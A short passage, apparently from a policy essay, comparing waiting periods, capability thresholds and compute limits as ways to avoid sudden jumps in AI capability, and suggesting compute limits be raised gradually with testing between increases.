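A waiting period carries less risk of a sudden jump in capability, because the company continues to train new models and only postpones using them for research. Thresholds based on capability would also prevent one huge step, so long as developers had to stop at each threshold, however many chips they had gathered. A limit on computing power for research carries more risk, because if a government lifted it suddenly, companies could use everything they had held in reserve at once. The government could instead raise the limit gradually, with time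 between increases to test whether each new model still behaved as the previous ones had led people to expect.
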